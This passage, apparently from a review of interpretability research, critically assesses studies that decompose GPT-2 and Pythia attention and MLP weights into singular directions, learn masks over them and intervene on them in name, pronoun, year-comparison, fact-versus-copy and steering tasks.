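Suppose a score is the sum of three terms, 6, 1 and −1, one for each pair of singular vectors. The last two terms cancel, so only the first pair counts. An earlier head that writes 2 along the first pair's direction then gets credit, but one that writes 5 along the second pair's direction gets none, even though it writes more into the space that the later head reads.

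Franco and Crovella traced 256 prompts with 106 different names. They analysed only cases in which a head put more than half of its attention on one token, and excluded attention to the first token, which heads often attend to when they have no information to move. They needed only one run of the model per prompt, with no altered prompts for comparison. The traces recovered many known connections, and they report that the connections generally had a causal effect on the model's ability to do the task.

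In a test by Franco and colleagues, random rotation removed the concentration of attention scores in a few terms, which supports the choice of singular vectors here. They also found that scores were much less concentrated when the features of interest were absent. But these tests examine how a score splits into terms, not the effect of removing a direction.

### Learning which directions a task needs

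Ahmad and colleagues searched all of GPT-2 small at once, whereas Merullo and colleagues started from heads with known roles. They applied the SVD to every head's QK and OV matrices and to the input and output weights of every MLP. To include the biases, they added a constant 1 to each input vector and an extra row or column to each matrix. This raised the rank of each OV matrix from 64 to 65.

They then gave each singular pair a mask m_k between 0 and 1. In the OV and MLP matrices, the masked pair writes

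σ_k u_k [v_k · (m_k x + (1 − m_k) x′)]

where x is the normal input and x′ is the input at the same place when the model runs on a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. At m_k = 1, the pair works normally. At m_k = 0, it carries the value from the altered prompt. In the QK matrices, the mask simply scales each pair towards zero, because mixing two prompts there would produce misleading attention scores.

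Training left the model's weights alone and adjusted only the masks, to minimize

KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σ m_k

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions p_m are from the original predictions p, and is zero if they agree. The second term favours small masks. With λ = 0.00015, a pair keeps a high mask only if lowering it would increase the first term by more than 0.00015 per unit of mask.

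Ahmad and colleagues used three tasks, which were indirect object identification, a pronoun task and a greater-than task. In the pronoun task, the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". In the greater-than task, it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with two digits that make the second year later than the first. They trained a separate set of masks for each task, on 1,000 or 2,000 prompts, and tested the masks on other prompts.

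| Task | Pairs kept | KL divergence | Same prediction as the full model | Accuracy (masked / full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 70% / 79% |
| Greater than | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | not reported |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 75% / 77% |

The pronoun result is the most convincing because accuracy fell by only two points. In the greater-than task, the masked model's prediction usually differed from the full model's. The different prediction may still be correct, since many later years are valid answers, but the claim that the masks had minimal impact on this task is hard to accept without an accuracy figure.

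The sets are also larger than the percentages suggest. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 non-zero singular pairs across these matrices, so 8.7 percent is about 3,200 pairs, or nearly 270 per layer. That is many more than the handful per layer that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

The other pairs in the OV and MLP matrices also still contribute, because setting a pair's mask to zero gives it the value it has on the altered prompt. Suppose a pair signals that a name should come next and has the value 4 on both the normal and the altered prompt. Setting its mask to zero changes nothing, whereas removing the pair would change its value to 0 and might ruin the prediction. The masks therefore identify the directions that distinguish one answer from another, but they don't show that the model could do the task with only those directions.

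Ahmad and colleagues say that their selected directions preserved the predictions much better than the strongest directions or a random selection, but they give no figures. Even with figures, the comparison would mainly show that training the masks helps. One could test the SVD itself by rotating the singular vectors at random, training new masks on the rotated directions and counting how many directions are needed to preserve the predictions. If the number were about the same, the singular directions would have no special role in the result.

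The masks agree with earlier work on the indirect object task. The mover heads identified by Wang and colleagues had higher average QK masks than most other kinds of head. Training the masks didn't require knowing which heads these were, so the agreement helps confirm that the method finds relevant parts of the model.

### Whether one head has several functions

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a single head performs several separate functions, each along its own singular direction. Their main example is head 9.6, a mover head. They calculated how much individual QK pairs added to its attention scores and labelled three of them:

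- The strongest pair, with a mask of 0.53, gives the first token of the text a far higher score than any other token.
- The seventh pair, with a mask of 0.64, separates people from actions. Names and similar words score 3.5 on average, and verbs such as "went" and "gave" score −4.4.
- The 28th pair, with a mask of 0.97, favours names, especially at their first mention. "Kevin" scores 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second time.

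The first two labels fit their numbers well. The third label's fit is less clear, because "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than the second mention of "Kevin". The pair may respond partly to a position in the sentence rather than to names.

Two other heads have similar pairs. In head 9.9, one pair scores the second mention of a name 2.31 points lower than the first, which resembles the effect of an inhibition head. In head 10.0, one pair favours the indirect object in 54 to 59 percent of prompts, only slightly more than the 50 percent expected by chance with two names to choose from. Ahmad and colleagues call this a partial bias towards the correct answer.

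These labels come from looking at scores rather than from removing the pairs. If the functions are separate, removing the seventh pair should make the head attend more to verbs without affecting its preference for first mentions. Ahmad and colleagues didn't report such a test, and they acknowledge that their masks don't fully establish what each direction does.

In the greater-than task, several pairs seem to share one function. In head 9.1, at least six pairs gave their highest score to the token for the year in most prompts:

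| Pair | Prompts in which the year scored highest | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| 26 | 90.9% | 0.00003 |
| 59 | 81.8% | 1.00 |
| 37 | 81.5% | 1.00 |
| 32 | 72.7% | 1.00 |

Pair 26 picked out the year more often than three of the pairs that training kept. Its low mask probably means that the other pairs made it unnecessary, so a mask near zero doesn't show that a pair does nothing. Ahmad and colleagues interpret the overlap as redundancy. The head may instead use a single direction for the year that isn't a singular direction, which the SVD spreads over several pairs. Comparing the pairs' scores across prompts would help distinguish these explanations, since parts of one direction should rise and fall together.

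### Switching "he" and "she"

Ahmad and colleagues intervened on individual OV directions in the pronoun task. They chose directions that had high masks, decoded to pronouns and behaved differently in sentences about men and women. For example, one direction of head 10.9 decodes to "her" and "she" and averages −0.27 in sentences about men and 0.65 in sentences about women. In each sentence, they replaced a direction's value with its average for the other gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. In some runs, they multiplied the change by up to 20.

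| Multiplier | "he" predictions changed to "she" | "she" predictions changed to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The first row is the most informative because it uses amounts that occur in real sentences. For "he", the directions usually determined the answer. For "she", the swap reduced the model's average preference from 2.84 to 1.01 logits but rarely changed the prediction, so other parts of the model must also favour "she" in those sentences. Swapping only the masculine directions changed 8.9 percent of the "he" predictions, which suggests the effect comes from several directions adding together.

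The paper's claim of perfect accuracy in switching pronouns holds only with amplification. This is weak evidence, because any vector that points more towards "she" than "he" would change the prediction if one added enough of it to the final residual stream. The intervention also skips the layers between the head and the output, so it doesn't test how those layers use the direction.

Ahmad and colleagues don't report the effect of random directions of the same length, but these would hardly affect the difference between two pronouns. Swapping the heads' entire outputs would be a better comparison. If that changed about as many predictions as swapping the chosen directions, those directions would account for nearly all of what the heads contribute to the choice of pronoun. The selection of directions also depended on masks from the same task, so the experiment doesn't show whether they affect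 pronouns in other kinds of sentence.

### Changing a whole head or a whole Jacobian

Some studies decode singular vectors but intervene on larger parts of the model. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B come to output either a known fact or a false statement from the prompt. A typical prompt is "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Certain heads push the output towards the true answer and away from "Indonesian". These heads may suppress false statements specifically, or they may suppress copying in general.

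Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention that these heads gave to the relevant word. In GPT-2, true answers became more common as the multiplier rose to about 10, then less common as the model became unstable and gave other answers. A comparison with changes to random heads showed that the trend depended on the chosen heads. When the prompt contained a true statement instead, strengthening the heads could also suppress the correct answer, so their effect is better explained as suppressing copying in general.

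Campregher and colleagues used the singular vectors of the OV matrices to look for the subjects in which each head specializes. Earlier researchers had done the same for a head in another Pythia model, found mostly geographical words, and noticed that the head's effect generalized poorly to questions on other subjects. Campregher and colleagues also found that heads affect some subjects more than others, particularly in the larger model. This fits the decoded themes, but changing a head's attention scales all its OV directions together. To test one direction, they would have to remove, say, a direction for countries and check whether the head's effect disappears for geography but remains for other subjects.

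Golden's steering experiment changes even more at once. Golden takes the detached Jacobian for a prompt s about some topic and multiplies it by the embeddings x₀, x₁, … of an unrelated prompt, which gives

J⁺₀(s)·x₀ + J⁺₁(s)·x₁ + …

This can push the model's text towards the topic of s. Golden gives one example for each of three models but no success rate, so we can't tell how reliably it works.

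Successful steering wouldn't show that the Jacobian's singular directions are features either. The trivial matrix built from a prompt's single input vector x_s and its output y_s would turn a new input x into

y_s · (x_s · x) / |x_s|²

which is just a multiple of the output for s. Adding this could also steer the model towards the topic. Comparing the two matrices, and then repeating the test with individual singular pairs, would show whether the detached Jacobian's directions add anything.

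### The same direction on different inputs

A weight matrix has the same singular vectors for every input, but their effects can vary with the input. The best evidence that a direction can play the same role in different tasks comes from a second task that Merullo and colleagues designed. Each prompt lists 3 to 20 objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. The inhibition heads were highly active on this task too, although the prompts no longer involved two people and a gift.

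Changing one inhibition direction could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object in the list, so Merullo and colleagues varied three directions together, testing 21 values of each. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to different positions. With around ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up. The unmodified model also does worse on longer lists.

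Setting the three directions to a region suited to the correct object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent for lists of three objects. For eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51 percent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. These results show that directions found on one task control the answer in another, but the method isn't a practical improvement because it requires knowing where the correct object is. The directions seem to mark positions in both tasks, but the position that a given setting marks depends on the length of the list.

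In ordinary web text, the inhibition heads were mostly active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. This makes it less likely that the channel matters only in artificial prompts, though the task with missing objects was designed to activate these heads.

Franco and Crovella found more variation in QK matrices, where the singular pairs that matter depend on the head, the two tokens and the task. They therefore select the pairs again for every attention score.

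Ahmad and colleagues report that some QK pairs behave the same way across tasks. The pair in head 9.6 that responds to the first token does so whatever the text is about, and other heads have similar pairs. But marking the start of a text is an unusually general function, and they give examples of this consistency rather than measuring it. A simple way to measure it would be to count the pairs that the masks for different tasks share. If the masks for the indirect object and pronoun tasks were unrelated, they would share about 100 of the 37,000 pairs by chance. A much larger overlap would suggest that the model reuses the same singular directions, although some shared pairs might simply matter for any text.
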